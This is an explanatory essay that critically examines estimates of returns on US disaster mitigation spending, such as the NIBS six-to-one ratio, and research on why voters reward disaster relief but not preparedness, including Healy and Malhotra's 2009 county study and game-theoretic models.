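There is good reason to doubt the estimate of avoided injuries. NIBS's $68 billion covers about 600 avoided deaths, 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress and a million nonfatal injuries. Even at $10 million per death, the deaths account for only $6 billion, so most of the rest must be injuries, at very roughly $60,000 each. A million injuries over 75 years is more than 13,000 a year. The National Severe Storms Laboratory, a federal research centre, has estimated that all American tornadoes together cause about 1,500 injuries in a typical year. Some wind projects protect against hurricanes, and official counts miss many minor injuries, but the grants protected only a small part of the population. If the true number were a tenth of the estimate, the overall benefit-cost ratio would fall from 5.8 to just under 4.

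The same issue can determine whether a single project's benefits exceed its cost. Route Fifty's *More Evidence Pre-Disaster Hazard Mitigation Investments Can Pay Off* (2018) describes a project for which NIBS researchers predicted $456 million of benefits over a century, or $11 for every dollar spent. Of that total, $432 million came from preventing people from drowning while trying to drive through floodwater. The remaining $24 million would cover little more than half the project's cost.

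NIBS also left out benefits it could not price, such as preventing the loss of family heirlooms and damage to ecosystems, which lowers its estimate of the return. But these benefits would have to be very large to offset a serious overestimate of injuries.

NIBS estimated that the grants save the Treasury about $770 million a year through lower federal spending and higher tax revenue. If that continued for 75 years, it would be worth about $28 billion at a 2.2% discount rate, roughly what the projects cost. This is close to Beider's conclusion that mitigation might pay for itself in the federal budget but that most of the gain goes to others.

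### Building codes, retrofits and infrastructure

NIBS published separate ratios for other kinds of mitigation. The highest is 11 to 1, for building new houses to the 2018 model codes instead of the standards of about 1990. Each year of construction to the newer codes costs about $1.2 billion extra and avoids $13 billion of losses. Exceeding the codes where it is worthwhile returns about 4 to 1, as does retrofitting private buildings, at a cost of $520 billion and a benefit of $2.2 trillion.

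Builders and owners pay most of the costs, so these figures do not show that governments spend too little. A stricter code costs a state little beyond enforcement. If a state does not adopt one, opposition from builders or buyers is a more likely reason than a shortage of public money.

Returns also vary widely around the averages. Strapping a water heater to the frame of a house in earthquake country returns 24 to 1, mostly by preventing fires. Buying out older houses on flood plains returns over 6 to 1, but raising them returns only about 2 to 1. Retrofitting houses exposed to wildfire returns 8 to 1 if the average cost is $16,000 and 2 to 1 if it is $72,000, and the researchers were unsure which cost was more accurate.

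The 4-to-1 ratio for infrastructure has the weakest evidence of the set. The team reviewed 859 grants from the Economic Development Administration and found only 12 that it could analyse, so it added examples of its own. The ratios for the grants ranged from 0.2, for rebuilding a bridge in New Mexico, to 31, for protecting water and sewage works in North Carolina. NIBS describes the grants as case studies without statistical validity.

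Location matters as much as the type of work. The earthquake provisions of the codes return 12 to 1 on average and up to 32 to 1 in the most dangerous places. For the grants, NIBS mapped each state's total benefits but not its benefit-cost ratio. Louisiana, New Jersey, New York and Texas each gained at least $10 billion, and every state in the contiguous United States gained at least $10 million. A state may have a large total because it received many grants, so the totals do not show where additional spending would bring the greatest return.

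### The six-to-one figure at higher discount rates

NIBS based its 2.2% discount rate on the cost of borrowing. In its 2018 summary, it says mitigation remains cost-effective at the higher rates the White House budget office uses, but it gives no ratios for those rates. They can be roughly calculated from the published ratios if the benefits arrive evenly over 75 years and NIBS discounted all of them at 2.2%.

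| Benefits counted | 2.2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| All except casualties and stress | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Property only | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

If the researchers left casualties undiscounted, as they did in 2005, the overall ratio at 7% would be about 1.7. On either assumption the grants' benefits exceed their costs, which supports the NIBS claim, but the ratio is much lower than six to one. FEMA has been inconsistent, because in 2026 it was still quoting savings of up to six dollars per dollar while requiring applicants to use a 7% rate, at which the same projects would return about two.

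At a 3% discount rate, mitigation still returns nearly five dollars per dollar spent, so the choice of rate does not explain the gap between spending on relief and spending on preparedness. The rate matters most for work that mainly protects property, which would often cost more than it returns at 7%.

### What an average can hide

Every project with a FEMA grant had to pass some form of cost test, so the average ratio of benefits to costs was always likely to be well above 1. Selection can also exaggerate the returns of the chosen projects. Suppose a hundred projects are all worth exactly what they cost, but applicants overestimate the value of half and underestimate the rest. A test that admits only ratios above 1 would select the 50 overestimates, and their reported average would be above 1 even though their true average is 1. NIBS avoided part of this problem by making its own estimates.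 It found poor returns for earthquake projects, whose sponsors had claimed much higher ones, and selection may explain the gap.

A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the marginal return, which NIBS calculated for some kinds of construction. Building new coastal houses two feet above the 100-year flood level, one foot more than the 2015 code required, would return nearly 17 to 1. Each further foot adds less protection, and the researchers stopped at the height where the last increment only just paid for itself, which was at least five feet above the code requirement in every state. The average return at that height is still 7 to 1, even though building any higher would cost more than it saved.

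NIBS made no such calculation for federal grants. Beider warned that average returns could fall if the government used up good projects faster than new ones appeared, or rise if disasters became more frequent. He also found evidence of unmet demand in 2007, when communities asked the Pre-Disaster Mitigation programme for $292 million and it had $100 million to give. In its early years, the programme used benefit-cost ratios to rank applications, but it stopped because small communities could not document their benefits as thoroughly as large ones. The change was fair to small towns but made it harder to tell whether the rejected projects were worse than the successful ones.

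Army Corps projects come much closer to direct evidence of underinvestment than the average return on past FEMA grants does, because they provide better evidence about marginal returns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*, presidents' budget requests had largely excluded Corps projects with benefit-cost ratios below 2.5 at a 7% discount rate, even if Congress had authorised them. For a project that lasts 50 years, a ratio of 2.5 at 7% is equivalent to about 4.7 at 3%. Some projects with an expected return of four dollars per dollar at the lower rate were therefore waiting for money. The ratios could be too optimistic, however, and not all Corps projects control floods.

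Critics of flood control object instead that protection attracts building into dangerous places. If a levee reduces the yearly chance of a disastrous flood from 2% to 0.5%, and such a flood would destroy $100 million of property, the expected loss falls from $2 million a year to $500,000. But if people then build until $400 million of property sits behind the levee, the expected loss returns to $2 million a year. The levee has still done some good, because people value the new homes and businesses. The harm comes when newcomers choose the site only because taxpayers will bear part of the loss.

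This objection is stronger against levees than against most of the flood projects in the NIBS study. A buyout removes a house and usually leaves open land, so it cannot attract new residents to the same plot. NIBS left out the Army Corps' levees, so its flood ratio of 7 to 1 does not measure their returns.

### What happened when disasters came

The best check on a model is to compare protected and unprotected buildings after real disasters. Advocates often choose single cases instead. NIBS, for example, describes a Los Angeles brewery whose owner spent $11 million strengthening it shortly before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion, a return of about 180 to 1. But the owner could not have known that an earthquake would come so soon, and a fair estimate would also include the many strengthened buildings that have never experienced a serious earthquake.

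Studies of many buildings are more convincing. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used insurance data to study the stricter code that Florida adopted after Hurricane Andrew. It found that the code reduced wind losses by as much as 72% and saved about six dollars for each dollar of added building cost. NIBS modelled a higher return, 10 to 1, for hurricane codes across the country.

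*Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) compared homes of different ages that faced the same wildfires. In California, a home built in 2008 or later was about 40% less likely to burn down than one built in 1990. Gradual progress in construction is an unlikely explanation, because the improvement appeared abruptly in homes built after the state tightened its codes, and there was no similar change in places without such codes. Neighbouring houses also benefited, presumably because a house that does not catch fire cannot spread it.

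Most homes never face a wildfire, so a code that makes homes less likely to burn can still cost more than it saves. NIBS examined nearly 48,000 census blocks and found that its model wildfire code would be worth the cost for new buildings in only 21% of them. The California evidence shows that codes can work, but the case for adopting one in a particular place depends on how often fires reach it.

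Both studies are about codes for new houses, so they support the NIBS ratios for building codes more than the six-to-one ratio for grants, which fund different kinds of projects, such as buying old houses or adding shelters to schools. Much of the six-to-one ratio depends on estimates of wind casualties, which would need to be tested separately against injury records.

### Estimates from outside the United States

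Research on other countries also tends to find that benefits exceed costs. The World Bank report *Lifelines* (Hallegatte, Rentschler and Rozenberg, 2019) estimated that making new infrastructure more resilient in low- and middle-income countries would return about $4 for every $1 invested. The report tested many combinations of assumptions about costs, disasters and economic growth, and the investment paid off in 96% of them. This result is more informative than a single ratio, but it applies to roads and power systems that countries have yet to build, and protection is cheaper to build in than to add later.

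In *Does mitigation save?*, Shreve and Kelman (2014) compared cost-benefit studies of disaster risk reduction from many countries. Most reported benefits above costs, but the ratios varied enormously, and many analysts had not tested how far their results depended on their assumptions. Agencies and researchers may also be more likely to publish successes than failures. These problems make it unwise to average the results into one global return.

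### The thirteen-to-one claim

A larger American figure appeared in 2024, when the insurer Allstate, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber's foundation published *The Preparedness Payoff*. They claimed that each dollar invested in resilience and preparedness saves thirteen dollars. Six of these are avoided damage and clean-up costs, and the other seven are avoided losses to the local economy, which the analysts estimated by modelling 25 hypothetical disasters. (This claim is separate from a NIBS ratio that is also 13 to 1, for strengthening homes against earthquakes.)

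Disasters destroy jobs and income, but the two parts of the total may overlap. The NIBS figure of six already includes about 70 cents for business interruption and living expenses, so adding seven dollars of economic losses to it counts some of the same harm twice. Wages are also part of economic output, so they should not be added to it. When a shop closes after a hurricane, its sales may move to a shop in the next county, and a national estimate should leave out such transfers. The loss from a modelled hurricane must also be multiplied by the chance that the hurricane strikes before it can count as an expected return.

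The sponsors had an interest in the result, because an insurer pays fewer claims if governments and homeowners spend more on protection. The same concern applies to the earlier 2018 report, whose sponsors included FEMA, which awards mitigation grants, and the International Code Council, which writes the codes that NIBS rated at 11 to 1. However, more than 20 independent experts reviewed the NIBS work, and its researchers published their methods at length. Political interests were also mixed. PropertyCasualty360's *Disaster mitigation programs targeted by Trump shown to reduce future costs* (2018) reported that the agencies that had paid for the six-to-one estimate had also proposed cutting many of the programmes it supported.

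## 2009: The finding that voters reward relief and not preparedness

Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters reward presidents for spending on disaster preparedness. They compared federal disaster spending in each American county with its vote in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and found that the president's party gained votes where relief spending increased but not where preparedness spending did. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness avoided an average of about $15 in later damage. Together, the two results imply that voters push governments to spend too little on preparedness, which leads to much larger losses later. The evidence for the effect on votes is considerably stronger than the evidence for the $15 estimate.

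### How the study compares counties

The main analysis covers 15,561 county results, five for nearly every county outside Alaska, which does not report its presidential vote by county. For each result, Healy and Malhotra recorded the vote share of the president's party and the disaster spending in the county over the previous three years. They converted relief, preparedness and damage into the same kind of measure:

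measure = ln(dollars per head + 1)

The logarithm stops a few counties with enormous relief payments from dominating the results, because a rise from $10 to $20 a head counts about as much as a rise from $100 to $200. Adding one keeps counties that received nothing in the data, since zero has no logarithm. The basic equation is:

vote share = county effect + year effect + *b*₁ × damage + *b*₂ × relief + *b*₃ × preparedness + *b*₄ × previous vote share

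The county and year effects, known as fixed effects, are constants. Each county has one that accounts for whatever stays the same there, such as being on the Gulf Coast, and each election has one that accounts for whatever affects every county alike, such as a recession. The White House changed parties twice in this period, so a county effect cannot capture whether a county leans Republican or Democratic, but the same party's previous vote share does.

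Suppose the president's party won 50% of the vote in each of two counties at the last election. Relief then rises from $1 to $10 per person in the first county and stays at $1 in the second. If the party now wins 52.8% in the first and 52% in the second, the method counts the two-point gain in both counties as a national swing and the extra 0.8 points as the effect of relief. It would still credit relief if the extra gain came from something else that happened only in the first county, such as a factory opening.

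### What the president's party gained

The table shows results from a fuller version of the equation that also includes preparedness spending from the previous election cycle. Each coefficient is the change in vote share, in percentage points, when the logged measure rises by one. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | 95% interval |
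|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 0.454 | 0.133 | 0.19 to 0.71 |
| Preparedness | −0.136 | 0.104 | −0.34 to 0.07 |
| Damage | −0.062 | 0.075 | −0.21 to 0.09 |

Raising relief from $1 to $10 a head increases the relief measure by 1.70, so the president's party gains 0.454 × 1.70, or about 0.77 percentage points. That is a large increase, from the 66th percentile of county results to the 93rd. The 0.454 coefficient comes from the fuller version, which leaves out the 1988 election because there is no earlier spending data for it. In the basic version, with all five elections, the coefficient is 0.347 and the same increase gains 0.59 points. Preparedness had no significant effect in either version.

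Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much relief spending it took to gain a vote. A 1% increase in relief cost about $122 million over a four-year cycle and gained 0.0045 percentage points, or 4,500 of roughly 100 million votes, at about $27,000 each. They cite a similar estimate of $21,000 for moderate precincts in Florida after the 2004 hurricanes. But the cost per vote depends on how much relief a county already receives. In a county of 100,000 people with 37,000 voters, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person costs $900,000 and gains about 286 votes, or roughly $3,100 each. The national figure is higher because most relief goes to places that receive far more than $10 per person, where each extra dollar gains fewer votes because the model uses the logarithm of relief.

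Some of the apparent reward may be favouritism, because politicians choose where relief goes. After adjusting for damage, Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. Controlling for the previous vote deals with much of this problem, but it would not correct the bias if officials could tell which counties were moving towards their party and favoured those.

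Relief money also arrives along with rescue teams and presidential visits, so the estimated effect of the money may reflect the whole response. Hurricane Katrina is hard to reconcile with the idea that money alone wins votes, because the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters had already judged the administration on its mishandled first response.

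### How much the preparedness result can show

Only 35% of the county results followed any preparedness spending, compared with 45% for relief. The amounts were also tiny, averaging $1.59 per person over the three years before the 2000 election, or about 53 cents a year. Few voters could have noticed preparedness spending that small, so their failure to reward it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a programme ten times as large.

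The coefficients also compare proportional increases rather than dollars, which makes the contrast between relief and preparedness look sharper than it is. At the averages for the 2000 election, one more dollar per person would have raised preparedness from $1.59 to $2.59, but relief only from $34.50 to $35.50. With the relief coefficient of 0.454 applied to both, the extra dollar of preparedness would have gained 0.15 points and the extra dollar of relief only 0.013. (Healy and Malhotra give 0.22 for the first figure because they leave out the 1 that their measure adds to spending.) So when they reject the hypothesis that the two coefficients are equal, they reject the hypothesis that voters reward an extra dollar of preparedness about twelve times as much as an extra dollar of relief.

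A fairer hypothesis is that voters reward a dollar of preparedness as much as a dollar of relief, and the data cannot rule this out. At the top of the preparedness coefficient's interval, the extra dollar would gain about 0.02 points at these averages, slightly more than relief. The best estimate is still that preparedness gained no votes.

### Direct payments and collective relief

Healy and Malhotra next separated money that went to individuals from money that paid for something shared. They counted compensation for lost crops as a direct payment and a grant to a town for clearing debris as collective. Some programmes did both, so they used a second federal database to split the spending. If 90% of a programme's awards in a county went to individuals, they counted 90% of its spending there as direct.

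| Kind of spending | Coefficient | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct relief | 0.522 | 0.129 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Collective relief | −0.051 | 0.160 | −0.36 to 0.26 |
| Direct preparedness | −0.130 | 0.514 | −1.14 to 0.88 |
| Collective preparedness | −0.101 | 0.087 | −0.27 to 0.07 |

Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments. Rebuilding a bridge after a flood won the president's party no more votes than building a levee before one. Voters may therefore reward private payments but not public goods, and preparedness may win few votes because it consists almost entirely of public goods.

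Only 0.4% of the preparedness money was paid directly to individuals, so the estimate of how voters respond to such payments is imprecise. Its confidence interval includes a reward larger than the one for relief payments. This result doesn't support Healy and Malhotra's claim that voters appear not to value preparedness "under any circumstances". They also classify spending by its first recipient, so FEMA's hazard mitigation grants, which go to states and local governments, count as collective even when they pay to raise one family's house.

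The result for collective relief is a problem for the electoral explanation of the spending gap. If voters do not reward repairs to public property, a wish for votes cannot explain why Public Assistance received more than half of the commitments from FEMA's main relief fund in the 2010s. The explanation works better for aid to households and farmers. However, several of the direct-payment programmes in the study compensate farmers for lost crops, livestock or trees, and Healy and Malhotra do not show whether household aid alone would earn votes.

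### Timing, size and other checks

A president might get no credit for a levee that opens after he has left office. Healy and Malhotra could test this explanation because about 45% of the preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. Voters did not reward those projects either. The study also found no size above which preparedness began to earn votes, although the sums were so small that few projects can have been large. It had no measure of media coverage, so it could not test whether voters reward the projects they hear about.

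Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic" in the study's title because voters will not pay for protection before a disaster. The study did not find that voters remember only the last few months, since relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Later work sometimes merges the two meanings. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025), for example, cites the study in support of a model in which voters reward what a government has done for them lately.

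The relief and preparedness coefficients hardly changed when Healy and Malhotra added controls for income and race, included spending in the five nearest counties, or compared counties with statistically similar chances of receiving money. When they removed each election in turn, the preparedness coefficient ranged from −0.189 to 0.007 and was never significantly different from zero.

Healy and Malhotra also tested whether voters rewarded other politicians for federal spending. Governors gained no significant reward for either relief or preparedness. The estimates for senators were too imprecise to be conclusive, though the preparedness coefficient was again close to zero. The study did not test members of the House or mayors, who may be more likely to open a new drainage scheme in person.

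By May 2024 the publisher's page listed 488 works citing Healy and Malhotra, but there appears to be no direct replication of the vote result. Repeating the analysis with elections since 2004 would be especially useful, because county spending on preparedness was so low in the original period. Researchers have come closer to retesting the other half of the study, on the damage that preparedness prevents.

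### How the $15 estimate works

Healy and Malhotra compared damage in each county before the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections with preparedness spending there over the two previous election cycles, again using fixed effects and logged measures. Counties that have just had a disaster tend to receive more preparedness money. They also tend to have less damage in the next period, simply because an unusually bad period is usually followed by a more typical one. Without a correction, the analysis would overstate how much preparedness reduces damage. When Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier damage and relief, the estimated effect of preparedness fell by about a fifth, from 0.134 to 0.106.

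The dollar estimate uses a third version, which also accounts separately for preparedness spending on emergency response, such as training. Its coefficient is 0.105, which Healy and Malhotra interpret as an elasticity: 1% more preparedness spending reduces damage by 0.105%. They convert it into dollars as follows:

1. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so a fall of 0.105% saves about $49.4 million.
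2. Preparedness spending over the two previous cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase costs $6.7 million.
3. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in one cycle.

The project continues to avoid damage in later cycles, but less each time as it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assume depreciation of 6% a year and a discount rate of 4%. Over four years these come to 26% and 17%, so each cycle's benefit is worth 1 ÷ (1.26 × 1.17) of the one before. Adding up all future cycles gives:

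total = $7.37 ÷ (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ $15

They give no margin of error for this figure, but one follows from the coefficient's standard error of 0.042.

| | Elasticity | Avoided damage per cycle | Total avoided damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of 95% interval | 0.023 | $1.60 | $3 |
| Best estimate | 0.105 | $7.37 | $15 |
| Top of 95% interval | 0.187 | $13 | $27 |

Econlib's *Disastrous Voting* reports that an earlier draft by Healy alone put the saving at $8.30 in one period, so the revision was small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

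### Why the true return is probably lower

The interval covers only chance variation in the regression, and several steps in the conversion to dollars push the estimate upwards. The regression uses the logarithm of spending per person plus one, so the elasticity is accurate only where spending is well above $1 per person. Preparedness spending averaged about $2.50 per person over the two cycles. At that level, 1% more spending raises the logged measure by about 0.007 instead of 0.01, which lowers the estimated saving per cycle from $7.37 to about $5.30.

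A bigger problem is that the calculation applies the 0.105% reduction to damage in every county, even though a county with no preparedness spending cannot increase that spending by 1%. If the counties with some spending suffered half of the country's damage, the saving would be about $2.60 per cycle, or $5.50 in total. Their actual share may well be above half, since populous counties have more property to damage and are probably more likely to receive a grant, but it must be below 100%.

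The gap in the data on Army Corps spending on levees and dams could also bias this estimate. If counties with more grants also had more of that work, the estimated benefit of the grants includes damage that the levees and dams prevented.

The assumed depreciation rate could make the total too high or too low. Healy and Malhotra took the 6% rate from research on the physical capital of American manufacturers. A levee should last longer than factory equipment, and the benefit of removing a house from a flood plain hardly declines over time. At 2% depreciation, the total would be nearly $28. The discount rate matters less than it did in the engineering studies because much of the estimated benefit arrives early. Even at FEMA's 7% discount rate, the total would be about $11.

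Other estimates are much lower. The $15 estimate counts only damage to property and crops. For those losses, the National Institute of Building Sciences' estimate works out at about $2 per dollar of grants. Petkov (2021), in *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation*, compared 904 coastal counties between 2000 and 2020 with others of similar weather risk. He found that a dollar of public spending reduced losses by $1.13 over five years and by close to $3 over twenty. His measure includes projects that counties paid for themselves, so his study is not a direct retest of the $15 estimate. His results also vary widely, and his estimate for federal projects in high-risk counties, $57 saved per dollar, is hard to believe.

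*The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber, 2017) found that 1% more spending on mitigation and warnings reduced hurricane losses by 0.21%, twice the effect in the 2009 study. Yet Petkov puts the saving implied by the paper at only $1.15 per dollar. The difference in savings per dollar does not come mainly from the elasticity. The two studies measured spending and losses over different periods, which can change the dollar figure far more. Davlasheridze and colleagues also found that 1% more recovery spending reduced later losses by 0.12%, whereas Healy and Malhotra found no significant effect of relief on future damage.

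All three studies depend on how accurately their data locate damage. Healy and Malhotra used a national database that often records one total for a disaster affecting several counties, and they split each total among the counties by population. Petkov avoided the database for this reason and used insurance claims and relief records. If a levee keeps one county dry while its neighbours flood, this method still assigns some of the damage to the dry county. That would tend to hide the benefit of preparedness, so not every flaw in the 2009 estimate exaggerates the return.

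Preparedness probably avoided more damage than it cost in these years, but the $15 figure is too unreliable to use as a benefit-cost ratio. It is also an average return. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra dollar per person, about $291 million in total, would have left Americans $4.07 billion better off, but they acknowledge that the next projects would probably return less than the existing ones.

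### Votes and preferences

Healy and Malhotra conclude that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Their data show how counties voted, and voters may fail to reward preparedness for reasons other than indifference. They may not know about the spending, may credit the mayor for it, or may approve of it but care more about taxes or abortion when choosing a president. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, similarly object that the study measured electoral returns rather than what people want, and suggest lack of information as an alternative explanation. County totals also cannot show whether relief changed anyone's mind or only led more of the president's existing supporters to vote.

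A president who cares only about re-election has little reason to fund preparedness if it earns no votes, whether voters dislike the spending or have never heard of it. But politicians may think preparedness does win some votes. *The Electoral Politics of Disaster Preparedness* (Sainz-Santamaria and Anderson, 2013) found that between 1985 and 2008 more preparedness money went to counties where elections were close. That is hard to explain if everyone in Washington believed the spending won no votes, though members of Congress may have sought the money to help their own re-election.

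Publicity could lead voters to reward preparedness if they do not know about it, but would achieve little if they know and do not care. Healy and Malhotra found one hint that publicity might help. Clinton's Project Impact relied on local partners, so it was probably more visible than most grants. In counties with one of the 57 Project Impact communities they examined, the change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable than elsewhere. They call the result only suggestive, because FEMA chose the communities and they could not control for other differences. Some of the communities were large cities such as Seattle, and the Democrats lost more ground in rural areas than in cities in 2000, so the gap might have appeared without the programme.

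## 2007 to 2023: Why preparedness might earn no votes

Healy and Malhotra's county data could not show why preparedness spending earned presidents no votes. The reason determines which remedies would work. For example, an opening ceremony for a new drainage canal will not win a mayor much credit if voters suspect she built it to enrich a contractor.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Researchers have proposed several reasons why preparedness might earn no votes, and more than one could be true.

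- Voters do not see the work. Building inspections and evacuation plans leave little to look at. If this is the reason, preparedness should win votes once people learn of it, and politicians should favour the kinds that show.
- Voters cannot see the disaster that did not happen. After a levee holds, people have a dry town but often no proof that it would have flooded. Evidence of the avoided damage should then raise support.
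- Voters discount the future. Patient people should support preparedness more than impatient people do.
- Voters suspect waste. They should withhold credit even from projects they know about, unless someone they trust confirms the need.
- Voters expect preparedness to fail. They should reward a plan that has worked but give little credit for the effort of making one.

Impatience is the only explanation under which voters would still prefer relief to preparedness if they knew everything the politician knows. The others depend on voters lacking information, so an experiment can test them by providing that information.

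### Security measures that voters cannot observe

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, modelled a government whose voters can see measures that each guard against one kind of attack, such as airport screening, but not measures that work against terrorism in general, which might include infiltrating a terrorist group. Elections push the government to spend more on observable measures than would make the country safest, and terrorists can respond by switching to a kind of attack that those measures do not cover. The distortion is therefore worse when terrorists have many methods to choose from. It is also worse when the government cares less about security than voters do, or wants to keep public money for itself. In the model, voters can reduce the distortion by making office more attractive, for instance by demanding less of the government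 in areas other than security.

Only part of this model applies to natural disasters, because they involve no attacker looking for gaps in a town's defences. But voters can still see a levee more easily than a well-trained emergency team, so the model predicts that governments will build too much and do too little training and inspection. It predicts too little preparedness overall only if relief is more visible to voters than any kind of preparedness. People certainly notice a relief cheque they receive, which fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that only direct relief payments earned votes.

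### Why a rational voter may distrust prevention

Even a visible project may win no credit if voters doubt the motive behind it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a model in which only politicians know their own motives. As Hartmann (2023) explains in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, the model assumes that voters can observe prevention, disasters and relief, but do not know how likely a disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. Corrupt politicians can profit from prevention spending even where the public gains nothing, so they spend anyway, and voters therefore treat the spending as a sign of corruption. Gailmard and Patty show that fully rational voters can be certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet still re-elect them at very high rates and be ready to punish any incumbent who spends more.

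An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Imagine 100 towns that may need a flood wall, under these conditions:

- Of the 100 mayors, 80 are public-spirited and 20 are self-serving. Challengers come in the same proportions.
- A wall costs $10 million. In a quarter of the towns it would avoid $30 million of damage, a net gain of $20 million. In the others it would avoid nothing.
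- Only the mayor knows whether the town needs a wall, and nobody else can find out before the election.
- A self-serving mayor values the kickbacks from construction more than a second term, so he always builds.
- A public-spirited mayor cares about the town, but she values a second term as much as $25 million of benefit to it.
- Mayors serve at most two terms, and each term brings a new decision of the same kind.

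Suppose first that public-spirited mayors build a wall wherever the town needs one. Twenty of them build, and so do all 20 self-serving mayors. A voter who sees a new wall then knows the mayor has a 50% chance of being self-serving, compared with 20% for a challenger. In a final term, a public-spirited mayor is worth an expected $5 million to the town, because she builds only where it pays, while a self-serving one costs it an expected $2.5 million. The voter therefore does best to replace every mayor who builds, although 25 of the 40 new walls are in towns that needed one.

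Public-spirited mayors can predict this. Building a needed wall would gain the town $20 million but lose the mayor a second term that she values at $25 million, so she does not build it. Only self-serving mayors now build, which makes the voters' suspicion correct. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

| | Town needs a wall | Town does not need a wall |
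|---|---|---|
| **Public-spirited mayor** | 20 towns: no wall, mayor wins | 60 towns: no wall, mayor wins |
| **Self-serving mayor** | 5 towns: wall, mayor loses | 15 towns: wall, mayor loses |

Eighty of the 100 mayors win re-election, and 20 of those left their town without a wall it needed. The voters know that some mayors did this, but a challenger would be a greater risk.

Voters would do better if they could promise to re-elect every mayor. Public-spirited mayors would then build the needed walls, and the average town would gain $7 million over two terms instead of $4.2 million. But once a wall went up, voters would have a reason to break the promise, because the mayor who built it would bring the town an expected $1.25 million in the next term, while a challenger would bring $3.5 million.

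The result depends on how much the public-spirited mayor wants to stay in office. If she valued a second term at only $15 million, she would build the wall and accept defeat. Voters would still give her no credit, but she would not underspend. An independent survey of which towns needed walls would solve the problem more reliably. Mayors of both kinds would then build in those towns, so voters would learn nothing about a mayor's honesty from a wall there. Publicity about the average return on flood walls would not have this effect, because voters doubt the need for this particular wall. Hartmann credits Gailmard and Patty with this point, which suggests that a slogan such as "six dollars saved for every dollar spent" may win a mayor few votes.

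The argument also requires voters to be more suspicious of prevention than of relief. Politicians can misuse relief too, but after a flood voters can see that houses need repair, while they have to rely on forecasts to judge whether a wall is needed. Healy and Malhotra's estimate for preparedness was slightly negative, as the model would predict, but too imprecise to show that voters punish it.

### Disasters that did not happen

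A common explanation for low preparedness spending is that voters do not reward politicians for preventing disasters. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, modelled a closely related situation in which an incumbent can pay to prevent a possible disaster. She loses the election if she does nothing and the disaster strikes, or if she acts and voters later learn that the threat was never real. With probability *y*, however, voters never find out whether it was real, as when a floodgate blocks the water and nobody can tell how high it would have risen.

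Fishman and Klunover call voters backward-looking if they judge only whether the decision looks right on election day. When voters cannot tell whether the threat was real, these voters give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt, because an informed politician is more likely to act when the risk is high. If the true risk is *p′*, her chances of re-election are:

- if she acts: *p′* × (1 − *y*) + *y*
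- if she does not act: 1 − *p′*

The incumbent does better by acting when *p′* is above (1 − *y*) ÷ (2 − *y*). Suppose prevention costs 20% of the loss from a disaster, so voters want action whenever the risk is above 20%. The incumbent's own threshold depends on how often the need for action stays hidden.

| Chance that voters never learn whether action was needed | Risk above which the incumbent acts |
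|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% |

When the true risk of disaster is 30% and there is a 50% chance that the need stays hidden, she wins 65% of the time if she acts and 70% if she does not, so she does nothing. Voters would have preferred action, which gives them 0.8 on a scale where a disaster scores 0 and a safe term with no spending scores 1. Inaction gives them an expected 0.7.

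But the table also shows that she acts more readily when the avoided disaster is harder to see. At 90% she acts against risks too small to justify the cost. In this model, she holds back because voters might discover that prevention was unnecessary. Invisible success leads to too little prevention only if voters assume the worst when they lack proof, as they do in Gailmard and Patty's model.

The incumbent in this model also cannot use relief to win back votes after a disaster. If a generous response let her win 40% of the time after a disaster, her threshold in the 50% case would rise from 33% to about 45%. Relief that wins votes therefore makes prevention less attractive to politicians, even if voters don't object to it.

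### Judging by results or by competence

Fishman and Klunover also consider forward-looking voters, who additionally use a decision to judge the incumbent's competence. A competent incumbent knows the true risk, while an incompetent one knows only the average risk. These voters reject an incumbent who seems less likely than the challenger to be competent.

This gives politicians worse incentives, even though it sounds like a better way to choose them. An incompetent incumbent has no information about the risk, so he does the same thing in every case. If he always acts, while competent incumbents act only when the risk is high, action becomes a sign of incompetence and voters reject anyone who acts. The only stable outcomes are that every incumbent acts or that none does, whatever the competent ones know about the risk.

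A numerical example shows the effect. Suppose the risk is 10% in four terms out of five and 60% in the fifth, an average of 20%, and half of all incumbents are competent. With backward-looking voters and a 50% chance that the need stays hidden, competent incumbents act only against the 60% risk. Voters score 0.88 on average under a competent incumbent and 0.80 under an incompetent one, or 0.84 overall. Forward-looking voters score 0.80 whether every incumbent acts or none does. Backward-looking voters, who judge only by results, are better off in this example, as Fishman and Klunover claim.

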